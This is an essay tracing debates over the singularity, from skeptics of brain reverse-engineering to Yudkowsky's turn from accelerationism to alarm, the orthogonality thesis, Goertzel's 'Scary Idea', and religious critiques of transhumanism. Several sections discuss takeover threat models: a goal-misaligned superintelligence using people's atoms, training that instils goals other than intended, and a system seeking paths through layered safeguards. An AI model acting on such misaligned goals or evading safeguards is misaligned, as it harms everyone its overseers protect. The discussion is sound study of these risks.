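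Other replies questioned whether anyone had to understand the brain. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks the argument into steps and finds three possible sources for the software: a scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent built from scratch. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, favored duplication, because a scanner can copy a system that nobody understands. On LessWrong, a commenter in *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule* thought Allen was too concerned with imitating people. Allen's example of something programs could not do was infer that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance, and the commenter guessed that once an AI could do this, human-level AI would be close.

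### What arrived and what did not

The critics were right about the routes that Kurzweil and Drexler proposed. Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler or reverse-engineered a human brain. A reader of Myers's blog cited the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who thought a whole-brain simulation was possible within ten years. Markram proposed the EU-funded Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023 without producing such a simulation. An enthusiast's blog still had a forecast of advanced molecular manufacturing by around 2025 in its header when its post *Clawdbot AI goes rogue!* described 30,000 AI agents talking in their own chat room in January 2026.

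The agents came from the third of Allen's sources, building something from scratch, but without the understanding he thought it would require. Engineers borrowed a rough idea of neurons from biology, connected huge numbers of simple units and trained them on examples. The trained systems are so complicated that engineers can read every number in one without being able to explain most of what it does. Kurzweil shared Allen's mistake, because he had expected the software to come mainly from studying the brain. A Slashdot reader made one of the better guesses in 2010. In response to the worry about modelling a mind's whole environment, the reader said that AI programs could do what is "usually called 'learning'" by using the real one.

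Language models also support part of each side's case in the genome dispute. A few hundred lines of code can define and train a small one, which fits Kurzweil's claim that the design of a mind may be short. But GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion adjustable numbers, and almost all its abilities came from the text used to set them. This fits Myers's claim that the design is only a small part of the finished system.

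Training gets around complexity when a computer can try an enormous number of adjustments and easily measure whether each one helped. Predicting the next word of a text meets this condition, since the text itself contains the answer. Protein folding, which Myers had listed in 2010 as an unsolved first step, met it too. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of many proteins from about 170,000 that laboratories had already determined, without calculating the folding process from the laws of physics. Myers had predicted only that no computer would derive a complete account of a protein's functions by 2020, and none did. Assemblers do not meet the condition so far, because no large collection of working examples exists and each real test takes delicate laboratory work.

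Myers was therefore right that the genome does not make the brain easy to reverse-engineer. Allen and Aaronson's broader conclusion, that capable AI was a long way off, has held up poorly. Four years after Aaronson spoke of centuries, AlexNet started the modern growth of neural networks. Language models have been able to draw the tightrope inference for years, though people still dispute whether this makes them human-level AI.

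### The missing ingredient

Skeptics now more often argue that language models lack something essential that more training of the same kind will not provide. The psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" (2022) that the models needed to be combined with explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought they lacked a model of how the physical world works. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019) that intelligence means learning new skills efficiently, and that a program can score well on familiar tasks through memory and practice alone.

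Chollet turned his claim into a test, as Jones had asked the nanotechnologists to do. The first version of the test, called ARC, used puzzles with coloured grids, in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. Language models did poorly on it for about five years. "ARC-AGI-2" (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version. The third version uses small games without instructions and gives them to a solver who has to work out both the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation published "ARC-AGI-3" in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best models scored under 1%.

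Eight months later OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, and 95.8% on the second version. Zvi Mowshowitz's "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026) quotes the organizers' explanation that the perfect score came from a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup the same model scored 70.3%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. Human work on the setup therefore accounts for some of Astra's last 30 points, but the rise from under 1% to 79% happened on the standard setup. Whatever ingredient the models lacked in March, they either acquired it by November or did not need it for these games.

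Mathematical results are also hard to reconcile with the view that models can only recombine what they have read. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991, so there was no existing proof for them to copy.

A skeptic can answer that games and proofs have results a computer can check, and that models still do worse on open-ended work such as Epoch's office tasks. A stronger reply, on Chollet's original subject of efficiency, is that models need far more text than people do to learn. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion words and word fragments. A thirteen-year-old has met perhaps 100 million words, less than a hundred-thousandth as many. Evolution gives the child a head start, but Kurzweil's calculation helps the skeptics here. If the brain's inherited design fits into 25 million bytes, it is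 too small to hold a large store of knowledge, so children must mainly inherit a better way of learning. Children also learn from sight and touch, which the word count leaves out, but children born blind learn to talk too.

Nobody has reproduced that way of learning, so an ingredient does seem to be missing. It is harder to tell how much work depends on it. Companies have made up for inefficient learning with more data and computing power wherever they could get them. This will be difficult in jobs that people learn from a few unrepeatable cases, such as running a particular office or negotiating with a particular government. A model that learned such a job as quickly as a capable new employee would be stronger evidence against the skeptics' objection than another perfect score on a set of puzzles.

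## How some transhumanists turned from hope to alarm

In November 1996 Yudkowsky, then seventeen, told the Extropians list about a new essay, *Staring Into The Singularity*. His message, *Sites* (1996), promised readers an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Within a decade he was warning that a superintelligence could kill everyone.

Skeptics had little to do with this turn from hope to alarm, because people who doubted that a machine could think had no reason to ask what goals such a machine would have. Yudkowsky's doubts came mainly from his attempts to design one, and he then had to defend them against transhumanists who still shared most of his hopes.

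### The case for haste

Yudkowsky chose his career after finding a passage about the singularity in Vinge's book *True Names*. He told the list in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998) that he first thought Vinge was right and then thought, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

Yudkowsky had also grown up distrusting people who warned about technology. In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), he recalled his father's remark that modern regulators would have outlawed the car to protect the saddle industry. He still thought the distrust was partly justified, citing an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year but causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying useful medicines. One reader objected that the estimate leaves out quack remedies that nobody tries to sell because they would never be approved.

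In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), Yudkowsky proposed to build a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He wanted to hurry because he thought that molecular nanotechnology was the invention most likely to wipe out humanity, and that only a superintelligence could prevent this. He wrote that a war that killed billions along the way would probably count as "at least a partial failure". He advised supporters to oppose any regulation of AI and to "evade those regulations if they are successful", if necessary by moving the project to Australia or China.

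Yudkowsky was already alarmed in the 1990s, but about nanotechnology. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* quotes a 1999 essay in which he called its deliberate misuse a virtual certainty and described the technology as "purely material (and thus, amoral)". He preferred AI because he expected a superintelligent mind, unlike nanotechnology, to have morals.

### Why he expected a kinder mind

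Yudkowsky later explained this expectation in a series of posts on Overcoming Bias. When people told him that intelligence has nothing to do with being good, he thought they were refusing to face how much intelligence matters. His reasons were that he had worked out his own ethics by reasoning and that nobody can explain a moral puzzle to a chimpanzee. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he summarized his conclusion as "superintelligence would necessarily imply supermorality". But the chimpanzee example shows only that moral reasoning requires some intelligence, not that enough intelligence makes anyone moral.

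By 1997 he had a more elaborate argument, which he reconstructed in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*:

1. Either life has a meaning, so that some outcomes really are better than others, or nothing matters.
2. If nothing matters, building a superintelligence is no worse than anything else, so we can ignore this possibility when deciding.
3. If life has a meaning, a superintelligence is more likely than people to discover it, and will then do what is right.
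4. Therefore people should build one.

Ignoring the case in which nothing matters is legitimate. Let p be the probability that life has a meaning, and let B and N be the values of building and not building if it does. The expected values are p × B + (1 − p) × 0 and p × N + (1 − p) × 0. The second term is zero in both, so the choice depends only on B and N.

The argument wrongly assumes that a mind that discovers what is right must do it. Yudkowsky had thought of "should" as a force that would move any mind that understood it. If no such force exists, a machine could be indifferent to outcomes that matter enormously to people. The argument omits this possibility, in which building the machine could be the worst choice available.

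Yudkowsky first noticed part of this problem in 2000. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he recalled wondering whether some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life were meaningless. One of them was probably Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky considered this a small gap in a nearly perfect theory, but he did not want Atkins to regret helping him. So he began designing a fallback morality for a machine that found no meaning on its own, and for the first time he had to think about how to put goals into a program.

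### *Creating Friendly AI*

In his book-length paper *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that benefits people and doesn't harm them, however far it advances beyond human ability. He ruled out any safeguard that depended on the AI staying stupid or believing something false, and thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain it by force.

Yudkowsky was still optimistic. He considered the objection that an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, might turn the solar system into a computer and kill everyone. He answered that the story frightens us because we recognize the outcome as unfriendly, and that an AI with the same understanding would recognize it too. He hoped a perfect design would do the friendly thing even if every programmer had defined friendliness wrongly. He also considered regulation and "relinquishment"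 (giving up a dangerous line of research) harmful.

Other transhumanists welcomed the paper. Goertzel called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in years, and Drexler also praised it. Kurzweil's website had already published a short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001). Friendly AI was then an addition to the shared project of building a superintelligence, and few people saw it as a reason to stop.

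### Goals and intelligence can vary independently

In 2001 Yudkowsky recommended a friendly design as a precaution, though he wasn't sure that a superintelligence could have a destructive or pointless goal. The LessWrong Wiki dates his final change of mind to 2003. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he traced it to a science-fiction story he was writing about a physical effect that forced certain outcomes without any mind behind it. He saw that this effect, natural selection and human intelligence all pushed the future into a small part of what was possible. He called anything that does this an optimization process.

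We can describe such a machine by the rule it uses to choose an action:

value of an action = the sum, over all outcomes, of P(outcome, given the action) × U(outcome)

P is the machine's estimate of how likely each outcome is, and U is its score for that outcome. The machine takes the action with the highest expected score. A more intelligent machine estimates P more accurately and finds better actions to consider, but nothing in the rule changes U. A machine that scores outcomes by the number of paperclips will therefore get better at making paperclips as it gets smarter. U will include people's welfare only if somebody puts it there.

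Yudkowsky reexamined his 1997 design and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for no purpose, turning everything within reach into general-purpose tools such as "computers without programs to run".

Philosophers now call this independence of goals and intelligence the orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky paired it with a second claim, "instrumental convergence", in a list that the economist Bryan Caplan reproduced (Caplan 2016). A paperclip maximizer would not hate anyone, but it could use the atoms in people's bodies, so it would make fewer paperclips if it left them alive. Caplan doubted Yudkowsky's warnings but agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

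The thesis refutes the young Yudkowsky's belief that a superintelligence must be good. It doesn't show that one is likely to be bad, because it only concerns which minds are possible. The formula is also an idealization, since people's goals often change as they learn and a trained neural network contains no part labelled U. The warning needs the further premise that builders will find it hard to give a machine the goals they intend.

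Yudkowsky debated this premise with Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who wanted to train machines to value human happiness as shown in faces, voices and body language. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky defended his objection that such a machine might fill the world with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognize expressions better than people and would not be fooled. He also accused Yudkowsky of a "preference for drama over reason".

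Hibbard's reply covers a machine that mistakes a picture for a face, but not one that knows the difference and still wants the pictures because training taught it to value whatever sets off its smile detector. The same distinction between knowing and wanting weakens Yudkowsky's own 2001 answer about the Riemann hypothesis. But his smile example shows only that the training examples fit both goals, not which goal a machine would learn.

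### Joy, Bostrom and More

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, became alarmed because he took the transhumanists seriously. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), published in *Wired*, he described meeting Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998 and receiving part of Kurzweil's next book. There he read a warning that people might come to depend on machines so completely that turning them off would be suicide. He found the reasoning persuasive, then turned the page and learned that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. He found similar ideas in a book by Moravec, who expected robots to displace people as North American mammals had displaced most South American marsupials.

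Joy worried most that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology could copy themselves. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities, but he thought a small group with the right knowledge could release a self-copying machine or germ. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He noted that even Kurzweil gave humanity only "a better than even chance of making it through". Joy wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work.

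Kurzweil opposed this but defended Joy's view of what was feasible. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he described a Nobel laureate who had dismissed Joy's fears, saying that self-copying nanomachines were a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that they would take a hundred years at the current rate of progress, but he thought that rate doubled every decade, so they would take only 25 to 30. Both men expected nanotechnology much too soon. But Joy's concern about small groups doesn't depend on self-copying nanomachines, since engineered germs raise it too.

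The Singularity Institute answered Joy differently. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, argued that a restrictive worldwide treaty would be hard to enforce and proposed building Friendly AI instead.

Bostrom gave these worries a common framework in "Existential Risks" (2002), published in a journal that began as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. He defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. The loss of that potential mattered to him because, as a transhumanist, he expected a great future. The dangers he listed included the misuse of nanotechnology and a badly programmed superintelligence, such as a machine that turns the solar system into a calculating device to solve a mathematical problem. Yudkowsky had discussed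 an objection with a similar scenario the year before.

Bostrom also explained that ordinary caution might fail because societies usually make technology safer by learning from accidents, and nobody can learn from an accident that leaves no survivors. He thought it would be a mistake to put the total risk below 25%. He wanted people to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones rather than give up whole fields.

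More was concerned about the opposite mistake. He wrote the "proactionary principle" in 2004 as an alternative to the precautionary principle, which lets regulators restrict a technology before anyone has proved it harmful. He asked regulators to judge risks by scientific evidence, keep restrictions in proportion to the likely harm, and count what people lose when a useful invention comes late or never. The estimate about slow drug approval illustrates his point, because patients who die waiting for a drug attract less attention than patients harmed by one.

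This is good advice for medicines, where regulators can withdraw a harmful product. But the comparison may fail for more powerful inventions, as a reader of Yudkowsky's post on technophilia pointed out. An unsafe steam engine in 1800 might have killed dozens of people, so we can learn little from the history of steam engines about a technology that could kill everyone. More's principle doesn't exclude Bostrom's concern, since regulators following it would consider how large a harm could be. However, it gives no special weight to irreversible harms and doesn't specify how to estimate the chance of something that has never happened.

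### Goertzel and the "scary idea"

Yudkowsky was alarmed but still hopeful. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he imagined a good superintelligence that would give the world better rules, fade into the background, and disappear when people no longer needed it. His institute still wanted someone to build such a machine, but only if its builders could first establish that the design was safe.

Goertzel was building an AI without such a design. The institute had helped fund his open-source project, OpenCog, in 2008, and he had held the title of director of research at the institute. When he wrote about the project on his blog in 2010, commenters told him that he might kill everyone. One compared his work to the Holocaust. He answered that October in a post on what he called the institute's "Scary Idea". The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also published the post on its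 website.

Goertzel defined the idea as the claim that anyone who builds advanced AI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He could not find a clear argument for it, so he assembled one from four premises:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon drift away from them.
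- Once an AI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely and people could hardly stop it.
- A hard takeoff from a design that is not provably friendly will very probably produce an AI that does not respect people's right to exist.

He found the premise about random minds plausible but rejected the claim about fragile values, because human values had survived many changes over history. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after an AI had obviously reached the level of a very intelligent person, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual. He had seen no careful argument that the outcome would then be deadly.

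He also doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe. A proof about a computer in the real world depends on physics that scientists may later revise, and nobody had turned "safety" into a precise mathematical goal. He had sketched one design that might allow a proof, but it needed far too much computing power to run. He proposed instead to build simple systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study their ethics by experiment. Humanity could then decide whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch for dangerous technology.

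Goertzel worried about the harm from delay too. He wrote that if advanced AI could cure diseases, people who avoided building it because of speculative fears were "killing my grandma".

Members of Yudkowsky's community answered that Goertzel had misunderstood the fragility of values. They were less worried about an AI drifting away from human values than about programmers failing to give it those values in the first place. Another reply was that if Goertzel planned to give his AI the right goals before any takeoff, he was already working on Friendly AI, and the dispute was about how precisely he had to understand those goals. Two years later, Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, debated Goertzel in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012). They began by agreeing that technology could prevent involuntary death, that people could improve themselves by merging with machines,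 and that humanity was on a risky course. Goertzel also accepted that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value. A reader asked how he could then be so confident that his own project would lead to a good one.

Goertzel was right to ask for a step-by-step argument and to point out that showing a disaster is possible doesn't show that it is likely. But his opponents' case for delay didn't depend on disaster being likely, because a 5% chance of killing everyone would be reason enough to delay a project if the delay reduced the danger.

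AI companies have since taken something like Goertzel's experimental route. Their systems became capable over several years, and researchers could study each generation before the next arrived. This supports his expectation of a gradual approach. But he also expected the experiments to produce a solid theory of AI ethics, followed by a collective decision about what to do next. Neither has happened, and companies are still competing to release stronger models.

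### Accelerationists and the 2025 book

Outsiders did not always notice that transhumanists had split. Horgan admitted to Scientific American readers that he had gone into his 2008 interview assuming Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil.

Kurzweil remained an optimist. According to an essay from the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, he was calm because he believed AI would come from brain research and so be essentially human. Today's AI was developed differently, but one can still argue that models acquire human attitudes from the human writing they are trained on, though that writing includes the cruel as well as the kind. In 2023 Kurzweil declined to sign an open letter calling on laboratories to pause work on the largest models for six months. He thought its criterion was too vague and that those who paused might fall behind those who did not. In *The Singularity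 Is Nearer* (2024), he discussed the dangers at length but kept his date of 2045 for the singularity and expected AI to help control the threats it creates.

"Effective accelerationism", or e/acc, is a newer and less cautious form of this optimism. It began online in 2022, and its best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted as "Beff Jezos". Its founders, who have no particular loyalty to biological life, argue that the laws of thermodynamics favour systems that capture and use more energy, that life and intelligence are such systems, and that people should help the process along. In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen, a sympathizer, wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", a more general form of Goertzel's argument about his grandmother.

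The argument about lives is worth answering, but the one from thermodynamics is weak. A forest fire also uses up energy quickly, but that doesn't mean we should help it spread. People who infer what we should do from what the universe tends to do are repeating the mistake Yudkowsky made in 1997, when he expected the right goal to come from somewhere other than people's own values.

Some writers would welcome machines as humanity's successors. An essay in Arena Magazine suggests that people have always identified with the next generation, however strange its future looked, and could do so even if that generation were made of silicon. But children inherit most of their parents' basic needs and feelings, and according to the orthogonality thesis, a machine need not inherit any.

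Yudkowsky went the other way. He and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. They argue that companies now train AI systems without designing their goals. Training rewards a system for how it behaves, and many goals can produce the same behaviour until the system meets a new situation. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who use contraception. A superintelligence might know exactly what its makers wanted and still pursue something else. They want governments to agree to a treaty that stops work on superintelligence everywhere.

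The comparison with evolution supports the claim that training can miss its target. It is weaker support for the claim that "everyone dies", because evolution could not inspect people or correct them during development, whereas companies can test a model and train it again. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that there will be only one real test of a system able to defeat humanity, and that earlier tests on weaker systems may not predict the result.

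### The debate of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Yudkowsky met More, Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, a designer and long-standing transhumanist, for an online debate. All four had been active on the Extropians list. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), which sides with the transhumanists, described the debate as feeling like a revival of the list. Sandberg and Yudkowsky each thought he might have invented the paperclip maximizer. Vita-More said that they had known one another for decades and were "not aligned."

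More emphasized the risk of not using advanced AI, since ageing will otherwise kill everyone now alive. About 60 million people die each year, or around 0.75% of the world's population. If we assume, generously to More, that a superintelligence would end all death as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would cause as many expected deaths as a 0.75% chance of killing everybody. Someone who counts only people alive today should therefore accept the delay if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

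The case for delay is much stronger if future generations also count. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom calculated that, on a utilitarian view, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. But both calculations assume the delay reduces the risk. A pause in which nobody learns how to make AI safer would lead to deaths and bring little benefit.

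The debaters also disagreed about how safe a superintelligence has to be. Yudkowsky's opponents favoured the "Swiss cheese" model, in which several imperfect safeguards cover one another's holes. If each of four safeguards misses one danger in ten, and they fail independently, only one danger in 10,000 gets through all four. The model works well against accidents, but less well when an intelligent system looks for a path through the holes or when one misunderstanding weakens every layer. Yudkowsky demands near-perfect safety because he expects no second chance, while his opponents think people can correct mistakes as they go.

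Yudkowsky now considers Friendly AI a failed project. He called language models "black boxes", meaning that people cannot inspect them well enough to know why they behave as they do. Others replied that these models may only be tools for building a more transparent successor. The Mindplex writer thought every sufficiently complex mind is a black box, including other people's. That is true, but people can rely on one another partly because they share a biology and have long experience of each other, and because no single person is powerful enough to overrule everyone else.

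Joy's concern about small groups also came up, in a joke that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Some participants wanted a "technological immune system", with vaccines against engineered diseases and "lawyer bots" against harmful AI. Another proposal was to improve human brains so people could keep up with machines, though Yudkowsky doubted it would work.

Yudkowsky proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that defied it. He would count the treaty as a success if humanity survived, even if it caused a conventional war. His institute had once told Joy that such restrictions would be too hard to enforce, and Goertzel wrote in 2010 that humanity would never voluntarily halt technological progress. The treaty would rely on force instead of voluntary restraint, and would target projects like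 the one Yudkowsky had been ready to move to Australia or China in 2000.

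## The charge that the singularity is a religion

In the debate of January 2026, More hoped that superintelligence would save people from ageing, and Yudkowsky feared it would kill them all. To many skeptics, this has always sounded like heaven and hell. When they call the singularity a rapture, a faith or a cult, they may mean any of these claims:

- The belief resembles a religion, so it is probably false.
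- The belief meets emotional needs, so the people who hold it judge evidence badly.
- The belief draws attention away from present harms and from choices that belong to voters.

Critics often failed to separate the claims that the singularity forecast was wrong, that it comforted people, and that it took money from more urgent problems. The transhumanists who answered them made the same mistake. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a correct forecast can still comfort people or take money from a more urgent problem.

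### The rapture of the nerds

Many evangelical Christians expect a Rapture, when Jesus will take believers bodily up to heaven. The novelist Ken MacLeod applied the word to the singularity in *The Cassini Division* (1998). In *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), an online discussion of the two writers' new novel, *The Rapture of the Nerds*, a reader traced the title phrase to MacLeod's book. Stross had already credited MacLeod in remarks that Canavan (2008) quoted, while complaining that other novelists had turned Vinge's idea into "magic pixie dust that could do anything". Although the nerds turn out to be right in MacLeod's story, the phrase became a standard insult.

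Horgan used a variant, "rapture of the geeks", in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* (2010), where he called the movement a cult. He was answering a long *New York Times* article that described Kurzweil's successful admirers. Horgan wrote that he also knew smart Catholics and Buddhists, and that their faith did not make resurrection or reincarnation more credible. This is a fair reply to an appeal to famous names, but it doesn't address the forecast itself. His separate argument against the forecast didn't depend on the comparison with religion. He argued that geneticists and neuroscientists kept finding deeper levels of complexity, and that medicine had gained little from the human genome ten years after its first draft.

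In *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?*, an enthusiast writing as Singularity Utopia (2011) called the singularity the opposite of religion because it depends on human skill, not supernatural powers. That is a real difference, though people can trust human skill as uncritically as they trust a god. Some enthusiasts also behaved like a congregation. A Facebook group asked its members to send out messages about the singularity at 20:45 on the first of every month, and said that greater awareness would make it happen sooner.

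Religious writers made the comparison too. In May 2011, after a radio preacher had predicted the Rapture for a particular Saturday, Wesley J. Smith published *The "Rapture" and the "Singularity" Have Much in Common* in First Things. He told transhumanists who were laughing at the prediction that they were open to the same ridicule, since they also expected immortal bodies.

The resemblance counts against the forecast only if false forecasts are more likely than true ones to look religious. Suppose a skeptic gives the singularity a 10% chance and thinks a false forecast is twice as likely as a true one to look religious. The resemblance then lowers the odds from 1:9 to 1:18, or a chance of about 5%. The factor of two is a guess, but a very large factor would be hard to defend, because any accurate description of machines far more capable than people would include great power and sudden change,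 and perhaps much longer lives.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, studied the movement's resemblance to religion without using it as an insult. He called the movement "Apocalyptic AI" and found in it four features of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses: a world divided into good and bad, a feeling of alienation, a new world that ends the division, and purified bodies for its inhabitants. In the modern version, minds and machines are good, the biological body is bad, and people gain a purified body by "uploading" their minds into computers. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* traces these beliefs to the apocalyptic tradition in Western culture and notes that other approaches are common in Japan.

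The Japanese comparison is useful evidence because, if engineers with similar technical knowledge but a different religious background expect a different future, something besides technical evidence is shaping their expectations. The comparison doesn't show which group is right. Geraci's account also fits uploading better than it fits the intelligence explosion. Good argued for an intelligence explosion from the premise that designing machines is itself intellectual work, and a reader can assess that premise without knowing anything about his religion.

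### Carrico's critique of "superlative" technology

Carrico was more interested in how the resemblance affected politics. He knew the movement well, because he was a fellow of the IEET from 2004 to 2008 and the institute republished his essays. In *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology*, Carrico (2007) argued that transhumanists had turned three attributes of God into goals for technology, each of which also had an ordinary counterpart.

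| Attribute of God | Transhumanist goal | Ordinary counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing everything | Superintelligence | Knowledge that people can justify to one another |
| Unlimited power | Superlongevity | Healthcare that people freely choose |
| Perfect goodness | Superabundance | Wealth held in common |

Carrico argued that each goal takes its practical content from its ordinary counterpart and its emotional force from its divine one. Superlongevity, in his view, has no definite meaning apart from better medicine, but it excites people because it hints at an escape from death. He thought the divine attributes were incoherent even when applied to God, since theologians had never reconciled them. He objected most to the loss of politics, arguing that "we will never transcend our need of one another". People with conflicting interests have to settle questions about medicine and wealth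 together, but he thought believers in a transcendent future had already chosen the outcome.

The scheme is somewhat forced. A long life isn't unlimited power, and *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (Carrico, 2013) replaced superlongevity with "supercapacitation". The point about incoherence also doesn't apply to most transhumanists, who expected machines much smarter than people but did not need them to know everything.

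Carrico's 2013 article is better on the word "enhancement". He asked whom an enhancement would benefit, what would be lost, and which values it would serve. For example, teaching that raises exam scores may leave pupils less critical, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is an improvement. He was less perceptive about AI. He wrote that Moore's law was no more likely to produce a superintelligence soon than a growing pile of abacuses. Faster chips don't produce intelligence by themselves, but AlexNet had succeeded using graphics chips a year earlier.

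Two replies accepted much of Carrico's criticism. Lincoln Cannon (2009), a Mormon transhumanist, agreed in *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies* that superlatives were nonsensical and harmful. But he denied that transhumanism needed them, and compared it to theologies whose gods progress and are not absolute. Carrico had suggested that transhumanism without superlatives would be little more than universal healthcare and reproductive choice. Cannon thought it would keep its religious power to move people, and he expected something like it to outlast any ideology of "eloquent moderation". His reply shows that a transhumanist can do without absolutes, but he also conceded that the movement's appeal is partly religious, which was much of Carrico's complaint.

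The other reply came from a writer for The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, who thought Carrico's habit of calling transhumanists "Robot Cultists" made him sound as insular as they did. The writer added that transhumanists more typically wanted biological enhancement than robots.

### Emotional needs

Carrico usually refused to debate dates. In *Superlative Strategery* (2009), a page of posts from his blog, he told a transhumanist that the useful question was why people who hoped for these outcomes found them so desirable and plausible. He suggested that most believers could meet the same needs with a good therapist, a book of poems or "a big bottle". Jones, the physicist who had criticized Drexler's plans, similarly thought that many transhumanists' attachment to molecular manufacturing came from "the coupling of group-think and wishful thinking", a view Carrico quoted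 in *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?* (2007).

A commenter called Extropia answered that Carrico was as certain as any creationist and was therefore the true believer. Carrico replied that he held strong opinions, not certainties, and that people who make extraordinary claims have to persuade the skeptics. He pointed to citation indexes as evidence that scientists did not take Kurzweil's or Drexler's boldest claims seriously. He was right about the burden of proof, and in 2009 the lack of citations was fair evidence about expert opinion. But he also thought that arguing on the transhumanists' terms would concede too much to them, and without examining their arguments he could not find out whether they were good.

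Some evidence suggests wishful thinking. The *New York Times* article that annoyed Horgan reported that Kurzweil intended to live for hundreds of years and bring back his dead father. His forecast about life expectancy also erred in the direction he hoped for.

Wishful thinking explains the views of people who expect disaster less well. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, an interview with Sirius (2023), the philosopher Émile Torres recalled that Yudkowsky grew up believing he would live forever. Wishful thinking should have kept him from deciding that superintelligence would probably kill him. A skeptic could answer that alarm meets other emotional needs, such as the wish to save the world. But if emotional needs can explain both hope and despair, they don't help anyone judge which is justified.

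### "If" and "when"

The claim that distant risks distract from present ones also goes back to Carrico's blog. In October 2007 Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist blogger, defended the Singularity Institute there. He wrote that technologies for raising intelligence were a matter of "when", not "if", and that people had a duty to maximize the chance that any resulting superintelligence would care about all of humanity. He recalled that a few thousand Europeans with somewhat better technology had enslaved populations of millions.

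Carrico replied with a long list of "if"s and compared the scenario to the return of Jesus or the arrival of flying saucers. A chain of uncertain steps does reduce a probability, as Yudkowsky had argued against Kurzweil. Five steps that each have a 50% chance leave a probability of about 3%, which would still be an alarming chance of human extinction. Carrico said he did not "utterly" discount the 5% risk his opponents liked to cite, though he thought they had made the number up.

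His main objection was that talk of superintelligence would pull budgets away from urgent needs and distort research on existing problems, such as malware and automated weapons. He wanted treaties on such weapons, international policing of malware and an end to secret military budgets. In a summary in P2P Foundation's *The necessary critique of transhumanism*, he added that the phrase "existential risk" steered discussion towards centralized, military-style responses. Aaronson, who was much friendlier to transhumanists, also thought more mundane problems should come first.

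Carrico predicted that the authorities would shut down the Singularity Institute if it ever came close to building its machine, and that only corporations and the military would have the resources and permission to build one. He was right about the corporations, and his prediction has been more accurate than Yudkowsky's expectation that a small team could do it. Carrico's point also gives people who fear superintelligence a reason to care, as he does, about who owns the technology.

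The word "when" also bothered him because, if a technology is certain to arrive, nobody has to ask voters whether they want it. This is a real danger, and Torres's case shows how persuasive the reasoning can be. Torres told Sirius that they had first criticized transhumanism, then joined it largely because its technologies seemed inevitable and helping to steer them seemed the best course. Yudkowsky's proposed treaty rests on the opposite assumption, that governments can still refuse.

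### The TESCREAL bundle

By 2023 Torres had turned against the movement. With Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her research on bias in AI, they grouped seven sets of ideas under the acronym TESCREAL:

- transhumanism
- Extropianism
- singularitarianism, the belief that a singularity is coming and will be central to humanity's future
- cosmism, which in Goertzel's version expects minds to leave biology behind and transform the universe
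- Rationalism, the community that grew up around LessWrong
- effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible
- longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future should be a top moral priority

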